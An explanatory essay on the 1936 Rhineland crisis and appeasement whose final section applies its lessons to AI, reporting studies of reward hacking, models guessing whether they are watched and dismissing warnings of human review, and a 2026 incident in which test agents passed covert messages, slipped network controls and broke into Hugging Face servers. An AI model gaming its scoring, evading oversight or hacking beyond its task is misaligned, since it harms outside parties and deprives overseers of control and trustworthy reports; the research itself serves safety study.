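After the march, Hitler also paid less attention to people who urged caution. Blomberg had lost his nerve in March 1936, and events had proved him wrong. The historian Bernd-Jürgen Wendt, whom Giro quotes, writes that Hitler could from then on scornfully ignore his generals' warnings. Hitler's success also discouraged opponents of the regime. The exiled Social Democrats received reports that their supporters in Germany were saying Hitler succeeded at everything.

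Ian Kershaw, a biographer of Hitler, argues that after the Rhineland Hitler came to believe his own propaganda about an infallible leader. Kershaw bases this on a change in how Hitler spoke, including talk of Providence guiding him. The most famous of these remarks, about walking with the assurance of a sleepwalker, is weak evidence of what Hitler privately thought because he made it at an election rally. But he also used his record in private to overrule doubters. In November 1939, he reminded his commanders that few people had believed in him when he left the League of Nations, introduced conscription, remilitarized the Rhineland and annexed Austria.

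Here Hitler was using 1936 as evidence that his advisers' warnings were unreliable. This lesson is more dangerous than a belief that France is weak, because it seems to apply to every opponent. A general might have good reasons to think that Britain would fight over Poland, and Hitler could still dismiss him for having been wrong about the Rhineland.

By then few of the men who had objected in 1937 were still in office. Blomberg and Fritsch lost their posts early in 1938 after personal scandals, and Ribbentrop replaced Neurath as foreign minister at the same time. Beck, the chief of the general staff, resigned that August because he opposed Hitler's plan to attack Czechoslovakia. Hitler's prestige after the Rhineland made it easier for him to take direct command of the armed forces when Blomberg left, though the Rhineland did not cause the scandals.

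### Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland

Hitler most clearly used the Rhineland as a precedent in his remark to Schuschnigg in February 1938, but this may show only that he found the precedent useful for putting pressure on Austria. German troops entered Austria on 12 March, and Britain and France only protested. The most important change since 1934 was that Mussolini, who had protected Austria then, had moved closer to Germany and now stood aside.

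In the summer of 1938 Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, its mainly German-speaking border region. This was a larger gamble, because France had a treaty obligation to defend the country. At Munich in September, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the region. According to Evans, in *Richard Evans Reviews Zara Steiner's "The Triumph of the Dark"*, Hitler had wanted to destroy Czechoslovakia entirely, and did so six months later in violation of the agreement. He settled for less at Munich, which suggests he still took the risk of a general war seriously.

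Munich seems to have affected Hitler's opinion of Western leaders more than the Rhineland did. On 22 August 1939, as he prepared to attack Poland, he told his commanders that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. This comes from a record of the speech that prosecutors used at Nuremberg. The remark supports the view Churchill made famous after the war. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* describes that view as the argument that appeasement only encouraged aggression, though Churchill was also defending the position he had taken in the 1930s.

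In the August 1939 speech in which he called his opponents worms, Hitler also argued that a blockade would fail because Germany could get supplies from the east, and that France could not successfully attack from the Maginot Line. He was about to sign a pact with the Soviet Union, which made Poland far harder to defend. Germany's current strength already seemed to justify his decision to attack, so it is hard to tell how much his opponents' past behaviour contributed to it.

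### The dispute over reputation

Political scientists have used these crises to test whether governments judge a threat by the other side's record. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) concludes that German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance rather than by the Allies' record. They believed the threats while the balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany. Press argues more generally that leaders in a crisis weigh the stakes and the forces available now, and pay little attention to whether an opponent kept earlier promises.

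Hitler's arguments and the generals' objections at the 1937 conference both fit this well. Hitler's remark about Munich fits it less well. The Rhineland is also hard to explain by military power alone, because Hitler expected France to do nothing even though it had the stronger army.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that Press and other sceptics draw a false contrast between past behaviour and interests, because governments often have to infer each other's interests from past behaviour. Hitler believed in 1937 that Britain had written off the Czechs. If he believed this partly because Britain had accepted the loss of the demilitarized zone, the Rhineland influenced him even though he spoke only of British interests.

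*What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that sceptics have looked for the effects of reputation in a way that biases their results. A government with a reputation for firmness may deter challengers before any crisis begins, and a study of decisions made during crises would miss this. The article cites research in which governments that made concessions to separatist rebels were more likely to face further challenges.

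*When the world's at stake*, a reply in War on the Rocks, questions whether their statistics measure reputation. A reputation for firmness is also of limited use against an opponent who is willing to fight. The reply gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who believed the United States would carry out its threat against him and resisted anyway.

In Hitler's case, the objection about interests is the strongest, but it is hard to test. In no known statement from 1936 or 1937 does he infer what Britain or France cared about from their response to the march. Press seems right about which arguments German leaders mostly used. But those arguments don't show how Hitler formed his confident view of British and French interests, and the Rhineland probably shaped that view at least a little.

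### September 1939

After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain promised to help Poland defend its independence. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and two days later Britain and France declared war.

Giro writes that this came as a complete surprise to Hitler. But Logevall (2020), reviewing a book by the historian Benjamin Carter Hett, says Hitler hoped for a local war but attacked even when it was clear he would very likely have to fight Britain and France too. Hitler's actions in the last week of August support Logevall. On 25 August, after Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland and Mussolini said Italy was not ready for war, Hitler postponed the invasion hours before it was due to start. A week later he went ahead, knowing the danger was real even if he still hoped Britain and France would back out.

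That hope was mistaken partly because the British had also been learning. A week after the Rhineland march, Ambassador Hassell wrote that its worst effect was the damage to Hitler's credibility. Eden had already warned the cabinet on 8 March 1936 that Hitler would break any treaty, even one he had freely negotiated, once it became inconvenient and Germany was strong enough. Eden still wanted a settlement with him, and so did Chamberlain as prime minister two years later. The occupation of Prague made that policy very hard to continue, because it broke an agreement less than six months old and Hitler could not claim that he was only uniting Germans.

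Britain was also better armed by then. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* points out that a government may make concessions to gain time to rearm or find allies. To the extent that Britain was doing this, Hitler was wrong to read its concessions as a sign that it would never fight. Chamberlain misjudged Hitler too, telling his sister in July 1939 that Hitler had concluded Britain meant business.

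Hitler was right, however, to expect that France would not break into western Germany. Britain and France declared war but did little to help Poland. The French army made a small advance into the Saar in September and then withdrew, while most of the German army was fighting in the east. The defences that Hitler had been able to build since 1936 were part of the reason the French did not break through.

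Hitler's failure to expect the British and French declarations of war in 1939 does not prove that the Rhineland or Munich misled him. Press argues that German leaders dismissed Western threats that year because the military balance now favoured Germany, so Hitler could have made the same mistake by looking only at the armies of 1939.

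## Would French resistance have stopped Hitler?

If France had resisted, Hitler would probably have lost part of the Rhineland, but it is doubtful that he would have fallen from power, and a later war might have come anyway. Accounts of March 1936 as the last chance to stop him often treat losing territory, losing power and preventing war as a single outcome. Louis Marin, a French politician, told the parliamentary inquiry in 1947 that France had missed an incredible opportunity to finish with Hitlerism, and that those who did nothing were partly responsible for everything that followed. Giro quotes him citing Hitler's later admissions, which are poor evidence.

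The U.S. Naval Institute's article describes the crisis as perhaps the last time anyone could have checked the Nazis "with relatively little effort", but later says that forcing the German troops out would have taken France and Belgium considerable effort and risked war.

### Would France have won the fight?

The French inquiry was confident that France would have won. According to its final report, an immediate, powerful counterstroke would have taken the French army across the Rhine. If the Germans had kept fighting, the French could have marched up the valleys of the Ruhr, Main and Neckar to the most important centres in Germany.

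Schuker questions the motives behind this finding. The Fourth Republic had just replaced the Third, which had collapsed in 1940, and the new regime benefited from making the old one look as bad as possible. A report that blamed the politicians of 1936 for missing an easy victory served that purpose. After the defeat of 1940, Gamelin also said that conditions had been exceptionally favourable and that it had not been his job to decide between war and peace, but he had given ministers no such encouragement at the time.

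Troop numbers support part of the inquiry's claim. According to figures Giro cites, France could have alerted its border troops within a day, and had 120,000 men ready in four days and a million in seven. Germany had about 60,000 soldiers and armed police in the zone. Schuker estimates that fighting on home ground made each defender worth three attackers, so France would have needed about 180,000 men. It would have had too few after four days and far more than it needed after seven.

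But Germany could have sent reinforcements. Parker puts the whole German army at 800,000 men in the autumn of 1935. By the same crude ratio, beating it would have taken 2.4 million Frenchmen, which is close to the general mobilization the French generals demanded. Parker still expects a French success, partly because the Polish and Czechoslovak armies could have shifted the odds further in France's favor.

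The U.S. Naval Institute puts the advantage of France and its allies higher, at about five to one. Roughly half of the allied soldiers in that count were Soviet, and the Soviet Union had no border with Germany. Without them, France, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia had nearly 1.2 million men against Germany's 425,800, or less than three to one. Even that ratio holds only if Romania and Yugoslavia would have fought over the Rhineland, which was on the far side of Germany from them.

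France would therefore probably have won the first battle, especially since the Germans planned to fall back to the Rhine under pressure. Crossing the river and keeping the French public behind a longer war would have been much harder. Friedrich Grimm, a German who reported on the mood in France that week, heard people say that if war broke out again, they would not know why, against whom or with whom they were fighting.

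### Would Hitler have fallen?

William Shirer, the American journalist, argued in his history of Nazi Germany that a forced retreat would almost certainly have ended Hitler's rule. Guderian told French officers much the same after the war. This is plausible because Hitler had acted partly to restore his popularity, which economic troubles had damaged, and a public defeat would have been far worse for him than doing nothing.

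But someone had to remove Hitler, and in 1936 only the army could. The historian Ernest May found no evidence that its leaders were planning to overthrow him if he had to withdraw. Emmerson likewise found no opposition in the army that was ready to act. Beck later conspired against Hitler, but in March 1936 he and the other generals wanted the Rhineland back too. They disagreed with Hitler about timing and risk.

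May also points to July 1934, when Mussolini humiliated Hitler over Austria and the German army made no move against him. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Hitler could disown the Austrian Nazis and no German regiment had to retreat. In 1936 he would have lost soldiers and territory days after promising the Reichstag that he would never capitulate. The generals might have reacted differently, but Guderian's word is not enough to show it. He was a tank officer with no part in the decisions of 1936, and he was talking to the French after Germany had lost the war.

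François-Poncet, who knew Berlin well, thought Hitler already had too strong a hold on the country to fall. He expected a French advance to anger the Germans and then lead to war. A foreign army on German soil could easily have made Hitler more popular, at least while the fighting went well. Dobler, the consul in Cologne, had predicted that failure would make Hitler unpopular, but an unpopular dictator can stay in power for a long time if the police are loyal.

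### Would it have prevented a later war?

François-Poncet thought that France would still have had to fight a war if it had marched in 1936, but on much better terms than in 1939, because the French army was larger and the German army, still being built, was short of trained officers. He gave this explanation after the war, but he seems to have reached the main conclusion early. According to the Evening Post's *Opportunity Missed* (1936), citing the Paris correspondent of *The Times*, he told his government within a month of the remilitarization that it had missed its opportunity.

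Giro quotes Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin from 1937 to 1939, who wrote that French resistance would probably have produced only a temporary retreat, while the Germans waited for a better moment. Henderson thought the right time to act had been March 1935, when Hitler reintroduced conscription. That date has some merit, because a French force entering the Rhineland in 1935 would have met police but no German garrisons, and the German army was smaller than it would be a year later.

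François-Poncet and Henderson disagreed about whether Hitler would have fought at once, but neither expected him to abandon his aims. Hitler did meet resistance on two other occasions, with very different results.

### The Brenner, July 1934

On 25 July 1934 Austrian Nazis murdered the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, in an attempted coup and announced that union with Germany was near. An Austrian Nazi legion based in Bavaria attacked posts along the border. Mussolini, Dollfuss's protector, sent troops to the Austrian border at the Brenner and threatened to fight if Germany invaded, and Hitler dropped the coup.

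Italy does not deserve all the credit, because the Austrian government crushed the rising itself. Hitler had also not yet sent any troops into Austria, which gave Mussolini the advantage that Maurin pointed out to the French cabinet.

Hitler did not give up on Austria. Henderson (1940) reports in *Failure of a Mission* that Germany had plans from 1934 to give armed support to Nazi rebels there. Nazi propaganda in Austria continued even after the two governments' 1936 agreement. Henderson believed that Hitler would have preferred to undermine the Austrian government from within, and that he decided to invade only on 10 March 1938, the day after Schuschnigg announced a plebiscite on independence. Schuschnigg had not consulted Mussolini, whose only reply was that the plebiscite was a bomb that would go off in Schuschnigg's hand. German troops crossed the border on 12 March, and the new Nazi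 government soon declared Dollfuss's murderers heroic martyrs.

Mussolini's threat helped delay the German takeover of Austria for more than three and a half years, but only as long as Hitler had to consider Italian opposition. During that time Italy fell out with Britain and France over Ethiopia, and neither replaced it as Austria's protector.

### Czechoslovakia, May 1938

In May 1938 resistance seems to have made Hitler more aggressive. On 20 May reports reached Prague and the Western capitals that German troops were gathering on the Czechoslovak border. The German high command denied this, but it had also denied troop movements the day before the invasion of Austria. Czechoslovakia called up about 170,000 men, and Henderson warned Ribbentrop, now foreign minister, that a war with France might draw in Britain.

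The reports were almost certainly false. Two British military attachés drove a total of about 1,200 miles through Saxony and Silesia and found nothing unusual. Hitler had not planned to attack that month, but when no attack came, newspapers across Europe and America celebrated, writing that the democracies had finally said no and he had backed down.

Henderson describes Hitler sulking and raging from 23 to 28 May. On 28 May Hitler ordered a gradual mobilization and set 1 October as the date for dealing with Czechoslovakia. He also began serious work on the Westwall, to guard against France while his army was busy in the east. Henderson had spent two years urging concessions to Germany, so it suited him to blame the Czechs and the press for Hitler's change of mind.

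But German records support part of his story. Jodl wrote in his diary, which prosecutors read out at Nuremberg, that Hitler had not intended to touch the Czech problem yet. According to the transcript at PHDN, Jodl expected this to change because of the Czech troop concentration and the resulting "loss of prestige for the Führer". On 30 May Hitler signed a secret directive that, according to the prosecution, stated his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia in the near future.

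The Nuremberg judgment, also at PHDN, notes that Hitler had already discussed the plan for attacking Czechoslovakia with General Wilhelm Keitel on 21 April, a month before the Czech mobilization. Henderson himself thought Hitler probably meant to find an excuse for using force in any case. The mobilization probably led Hitler to set an earlier date for the attack and made him less willing to accept a negotiated settlement.

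Henderson thought the apparent victory also encouraged the Czech president, Edvard Beneš, to believe that his country was safe and that he need not concede much to the Sudeten Germans. If so, Beneš drew a false lesson, because nobody had planned the attack he seemed to have prevented. The Germans misread the situation too. On the night of 21 May, workmen were demolishing a Berlin hotel with dynamite. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told Henderson months later that when he heard the first explosion he thought the Czechs had started a war.

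### The case for waiting

Even a leader who expected Hitler to go on to further conquests did not necessarily have a good reason to fight in 1936. A state starts a *preventive war* because it expects a worse war later. Suppose that expelling the Germans would cause 40 units of expected harm, allowing for the chance that they retreat without much fighting, and that a later war would cause 100. Acting now makes sense only if it lowers the chance of that later war by more than 40 percentage points. France should march if the chance would fall from 70 to 20 per cent, but wait if it would fall only to 40 per cent because a beaten Hitler would rearm and try again.

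Henderson's prediction of a temporary retreat is therefore a strong argument against a preventive war, even though he regretted that nobody had stopped the Nazis earlier. British leaders similarly feared that military action would leave an unstable peace that many people, not only Germans, would consider illegitimate.

The expected losses from war can change too. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British leaders thought the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany by 1936, and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. If a war now would bring losses of 40 and a later one only 30, waiting is better even if the later war is certain. On this view, British leaders expected war and used appeasement mainly to delay it until they were better prepared.

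This probably makes British leaders look more far-sighted than they were. Henderson wrote that until March 1939 he had kept hoping Hitler's ambitions had a limit. But when he saw Chamberlain before leaving for Berlin in 1937, he insisted that Britain must keep rearming relentlessly because only force would matter to Hitler, and Chamberlain agreed. The two men seem to have been hoping for peace while also buying time.

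Waiting also suited Britain better than France. Britain had a small army and a growing air force, so it could expect to be stronger in three years. France already had a large army, and Germany was outspending it. Mandel was probably right that delay favoured Germany over France. But the French cabinet would not act without Britain, so it followed a timetable that made more sense for its ally.

Henderson also justifies waiting by arguing that Britain would not have entered the war in 1939 as a united country and empire, with neutral opinion on its side, if it had not first tried to make peace. He was defending his own record, but British opinion in 1936 was so sympathetic to Germany's claim that a French invasion might well have turned many people against France.

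Sarraut's cabinet had to decide whether to march without knowing that a war would come later or that it would kill tens of millions of people. Marching looks like the obvious choice in hindsight because we know both, and even a modest chance of preventing that war would have justified almost any operation in the Rhineland.

### What resistance could have achieved

The surest benefit of a French advance would have been military. In May 1938 Hitler lost prestige but no soldiers or territory, so he was free to take revenge. In 1936 he would have lost at least part of the west bank. If the French had stayed there, Germany could not have built the Westwall along the border, and French troops would have been within reach of the Ruhr's mines and factories whenever Hitler threatened Austria or Czechoslovakia. But staying would have meant another long occupation like the one France had ended in 1930.

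Delay would also have had some value, since Hitler believed that time was against him and in 1937 set 1943–45 as his latest date for acting. A setback of three or four years, about as long as he had to wait for Austria, would have used up much of the time he thought he had. But he might have responded by hurrying, as he did in May 1938.

A French advance would also have shown whether the German troops would stand and fight, which historians still debate, and that France was willing to march without Britain. It would have proved Blomberg right and made it harder for Hitler to dismiss the next general who warned him. But Hitler might have decided only that he had moved a year too soon, since he had originally planned to march in 1937.

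## Do AI systems learn from boundary-testing that nobody resists?

AI systems can learn from boundary-testing that nobody resists, mostly when training rewards it or when one system leaves its results where others find them. Boundary-testing here means taking small steps past a set limit, whether or not the system intends to find out what happens. Some models also guess whether anyone is watching, and dismiss warnings that somebody is. But there is little evidence so far of an AI system seeing a violation go unanswered and concluding that the other side would tolerate more, as Hitler is supposed to have done after 1936.

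The fullest record of repeated violations comes from July 2026, when agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI staff had noticed earlier violations and let the tests continue. This resembles the lack of resistance in 1936, except that the agents that carried out the break-in had started work only days before and had no memory of the earlier violations.

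### Four routes

A language model is a program that produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. An agent is a model that can also act, for instance by running commands on a computer. If an agent with fixed weights and no memory breaks a rule on Monday and nobody objects, the copy that starts a new task on Tuesday is identical to Monday's. Unlike Hitler, who could remember on 8 March that the French had not marched against him the day before, the agent starts Tuesday's task with no record of what happened on Monday.

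An unresisted violation can therefore change later behaviour only if something else preserves its result. There are four main routes:

- Training may reward the violation, which changes the weights so that the model does it more often.
- An agent may see during a task that nothing happened, and go further in the same task.
- Agents may pass results to each other through messages, shared files or a saved memory.
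- People may write about the episode, and later models may train on what they wrote.

An agent that goes further within a single task after meeting no resistance most resembles a challenger who revises its estimate of a defender after an unopposed move. But the agent loses what it learned when the task ends, unless it writes the lesson down or training rewards it. Training can also change a model even if the model never draws any conclusion about its overseers.

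### What training rewards

Companies improve language models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task it cannot solve honestly. Eight honest attempts score 0, and two that cheat undetected score 1. The average is 0.2, so training makes attempts like the two that cheated more likely and attempts like the other eight less likely.

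Now suppose that two of the ten attempts break a rule but gain nothing by it, and all ten score 0. Nobody has punished the violations, but no attempt beat the average, so training strengthens none of them. This differs from Hitler's case, where going unpunished was itself the reward because it meant he kept the Rhineland.

Training can also reinforce a violation that did nothing to produce the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model that explores forbidden places before reaching a correct answer may learn to explore them.

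OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved in the break-in and found cases where violations had earned rewards. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a website that had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and also earned a reward.

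The first of these is clearly reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the break-in. Out-of-bounds probing of computer systems also increased during one of these runs. Rewarding this behavior would produce such increases, but OpenAI gives no comparison with a model trained without those rewards, so the increases alone do not prove that the rewards caused them.

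Experiments give firmer evidence. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied four models with publicly available weights. They told the models about ways to cheat on programming problems and asked them not to cheat, then trained them with scoring that the cheats could fool. All four models still learned to cheat under most of the training settings.

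In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) tried a much stronger warning. Partway through training, they began telling a model that it must never cheat under any circumstances and that cheating would be evil. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, because the scoring still rewarded attempts that ignored the warning. In the transcripts they read, the model never mentioned the warning, so it apparently did not reason that the warning was empty, as a government might about an opponent's threat.

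### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

People who cite the Rhineland usually worry that a small success leads to much worse acts. The corresponding worry about AI is that a model rewarded for cheating on programming tests will become harmful in other ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The best-known evidence for this is a November 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In it, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to cheat on Anthropic's own training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the effect was strong and consistent, and included sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. The researchers helped the models discover the cheats by describing them beforehand in prompts or extra training documents.

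Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with open models and got consistent cheating but inconsistent misbehaviour elsewhere. They combined six tests into one score. When they described the cheats in the prompt, the four runs they singled out as worst scored between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent. When they used training documents instead, the runs that learned to cheat scored between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent.

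The highest of these scores came mostly from a single test, called "frame colleague", in which the model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time. The published figures match a simple average of the six tests, so this test accounts for about 11 of the 12.8 points. The researchers also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The larger of their two Olmo models, which come from an open research project, misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The result for the smaller one was less clear because its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour.

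Yudelson and Ivanov found even less. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 from China and GPT-OSS 120b from OpenAI, on a wide range of programming tasks with flaws in the scoring, and the models found the flaws without hints. The habit carried over to some new tasks. In one, a model had to speed up a calculation and could try to obtain more processors than it was allowed, and it cheated more as training went on. But on the six tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored close to zero. The one exception was a test that Kimi sometimes failed even before this training.

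Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general willingness to do harm. When cheating in unfamiliar settings, the models often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. Both models were capable of wider misbehaviour, since they developed it when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples. But the original training may have been too short, or its tasks too similar, to produce it.

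The published studies may exaggerate how often cheating spreads. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce the effect. There is good evidence that rewarded cheating leads to more cheating on similar tasks, but the evidence is mixed on whether it leads to anything worse. A model's cheating on programming tests therefore doesn't show how it will behave everywhere.

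### Reading about violations

Golechha and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether written reports of an episode could influence later models. They generated about 70,000 fake news articles, blog posts and research papers describing the three cheats, and trained four models on them. The models learned the facts, but before any reinforcement learning, most became more inclined to cheat only when the researchers mildly encouraged them.

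Two of the four models scored significantly worse on the misbehaviour tests after training on the documents about cheating, even though they had not yet been rewarded for it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect at Anthropic. Once reinforcement learning began, both Olmo models learned to cheat without hints in their prompts, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

At that stage the models trained only on these documents, whereas news reports of one real break-in would be a tiny part of a new model's training text. The reports' influence could also be mild or even helpful. Another commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that models may imitate coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless, rather than something more sinister, because models now train on so much text about such agents. Nobody has yet shown that reports of a real incident made a later model more likely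 to break rules.

### Guessing about the overseer

Some models reason about oversight in a way that resembles a government weighing a threat. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines OpenAI's model o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or monitoring that is not part of the task as described. This reasoning was visible because o3 writes it out before answering.

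Metagaming became more common during training. In tests of whether it would behave well, the model wrote that it might be in such a test in 2 per cent of attempts at first and 20.6 per cent later. In one task with a rule against using code, it wrote that there was "no penalty for using code" and questioned whether anyone could know. It then noted that its commands would be visible and chose to obey. This is closer to strategic inference than to habit, because the model's choice depended on whether it expected detection.

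The model probably did not learn this from getting away with violations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this stretch of training. They suspect that thinking about what the scorer wants is useful in almost any task, so training strengthens it even when the model follows the rules. Behaviour also did not always worsen as metagaming increased. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its earlier answers, it reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of bad actions ended about where it started.

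A companion post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes an experiment that comes very close to calling a bluff. The researchers gave the model an instruction and a hint that a different answer would score better, then added warnings. When they stated what percentage of answers would be checked, the model followed the hint somewhat less, but sometimes still followed it when a check was almost certain. When they stated that a human would read its reasoning after any violation, it still sometimes broke the instruction. In these cases it often reasoned that nobody would really look, and in one it wrote that "they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review".

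The model was wrong, since the researchers did read its reasoning. It had relied on a general guess that there was too much data for people to review. Unlike Hitler, who had watched how Britain handled Ethiopia, the model had no evidence from earlier violations, because nothing in the task showed it that previous warnings had been empty.

One commenter on the post argued that a model might be right to expect mild consequences, since developers would be unlikely to do expensive retraining over a trick in a toy test. That would be a real inference about an overseer's resolve, but it came from the commenter and does not appear in what the model wrote. Metagaming also seems rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding tool.

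### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a specific software weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it from 7 July 2026, all supposedly cut off from the internet and from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, with some safeguards turned off for the test.

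Many of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the test.

On 8 July some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The investigators had about 1,300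 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they warn that the AI agents made mistakes in doing so.

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. METR's AI reviewers looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The two motives overlapped, but OpenAI's account, unlike METR's, doesn't explain why the agents would try to steal the secret code that proved a task was complete when they had already worked out how to produce it.

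The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they did not simply submit the code. They got this idea from the published paper about ExploitGym. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code. They broke into another company's systems partly because they expected more resistance than they would have met, which is almost the reverse of the usual Rhineland lesson.

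### Building on each other's work

The clearest example of learning in the break-in was between agents. The agent that had started the main message board was running out of its computing allowance when a new agent joined with the same task and a much larger allowance. The older agent sent the new one a file of its findings. The new agent used the findings to organize hundreds of others, and told some of them to look for agents that were near the end of their runs and would risk their own tasks to get information.

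The attack on Hugging Face grew in the same way. On 10 July an agent found working passwords exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next day the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's computers. After a second agent confirmed that this worked, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. OpenAI reports that by 13 July agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

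On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared store. They ran on a different model, which had gone through different later training. This is an unusually clear example of learning through files, because the second group could use the files without having practised the earlier violations in training. It also shows that an individual agent needs to remember little if later agents can find its work.

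Agents mostly passed on practical information about which methods worked, but they also learned what others were willing to do. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent had drawn a conclusion about what its peers accepted, but had no information about what OpenAI would accept.

### Silence and refusal

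Agents sometimes treated silence from other agents as permission. They had developed a custom of announcing risky plans on the board so that others could object. One announced a plan, waited about 40 seconds, saw no objection and went ahead. Another decided it could use stolen passwords because nobody on the board had forbidden it.

One agent's objection could stop another. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea after another agent replied that this would be deceiving a real person. METR found a few other cases in which ethical doubts limited what agents did, and one in which an agent decided not to join the attack at all. But such doubts rarely changed much, and the agent that objected to the email had helped to start the attack.

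Agents did not always recognize resistance. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. A few days earlier, an agent blocked by OpenAI's network controls had looked for another way out and found one. Hitler would have learned something about French intentions from a French army on the Rhine, but these agents seem to have treated a blocked connection mostly as a technical problem.

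Very few agents thought about the people in charge. METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking, and none that tried. Agents often wrote about avoiding automated security checks but seldom about avoiding human attention. The reasons METR lists for joining the attack include curiosity, assignments from other agents and a wish to help them, but not a belief that OpenAI would tolerate it.

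### Had earlier steps gone unanswered?

OpenAI staff had noticed several earlier steps but responded to only some of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the internet. OpenAI's own account is narrower. It says that an internal team saw this happen, but that as late as July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages.

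| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes during training | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission, partly by using shared notes | An internal team noticed; no shutdown recorded |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared store and scanned the network | Staff investigated an alert about the scanning and advised that the test need not stop |
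| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff took it offline, cancelled passwords, fixed known flaws and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | No containment until 20 July |

The decision on 27 June to let the test run is the closest parallel to March 1936. Staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving around the network, but apparently did not yet know that agents had gained administrator access the day before. Within two days agents were running their own programs inside the store. Whether or not any of the agents noticed, the lack of a response had improved their position, as it had Germany's in 1936.

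The parallel weakens after 5 July, because OpenAI then resisted. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agents as persistent and reports that they built a new version of the board after OpenAI had shut down the old one, which suggests a group that tried again after a setback. But OpenAI had erased the old messages on 6 July, and METR's transcripts show agents from the new tests discovering the method for themselves. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had set up a smaller one five hours earlier.

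The first message board may still have had some influence through the model's weights. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when that board existed. Its review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one run. OpenAI thinks this probably made agents more likely to think of a message board in July. If so, leaving the May notes unanswered did matter, because training continued while agents could still benefit from them. But the evidence for this comes only from OpenAI, since METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

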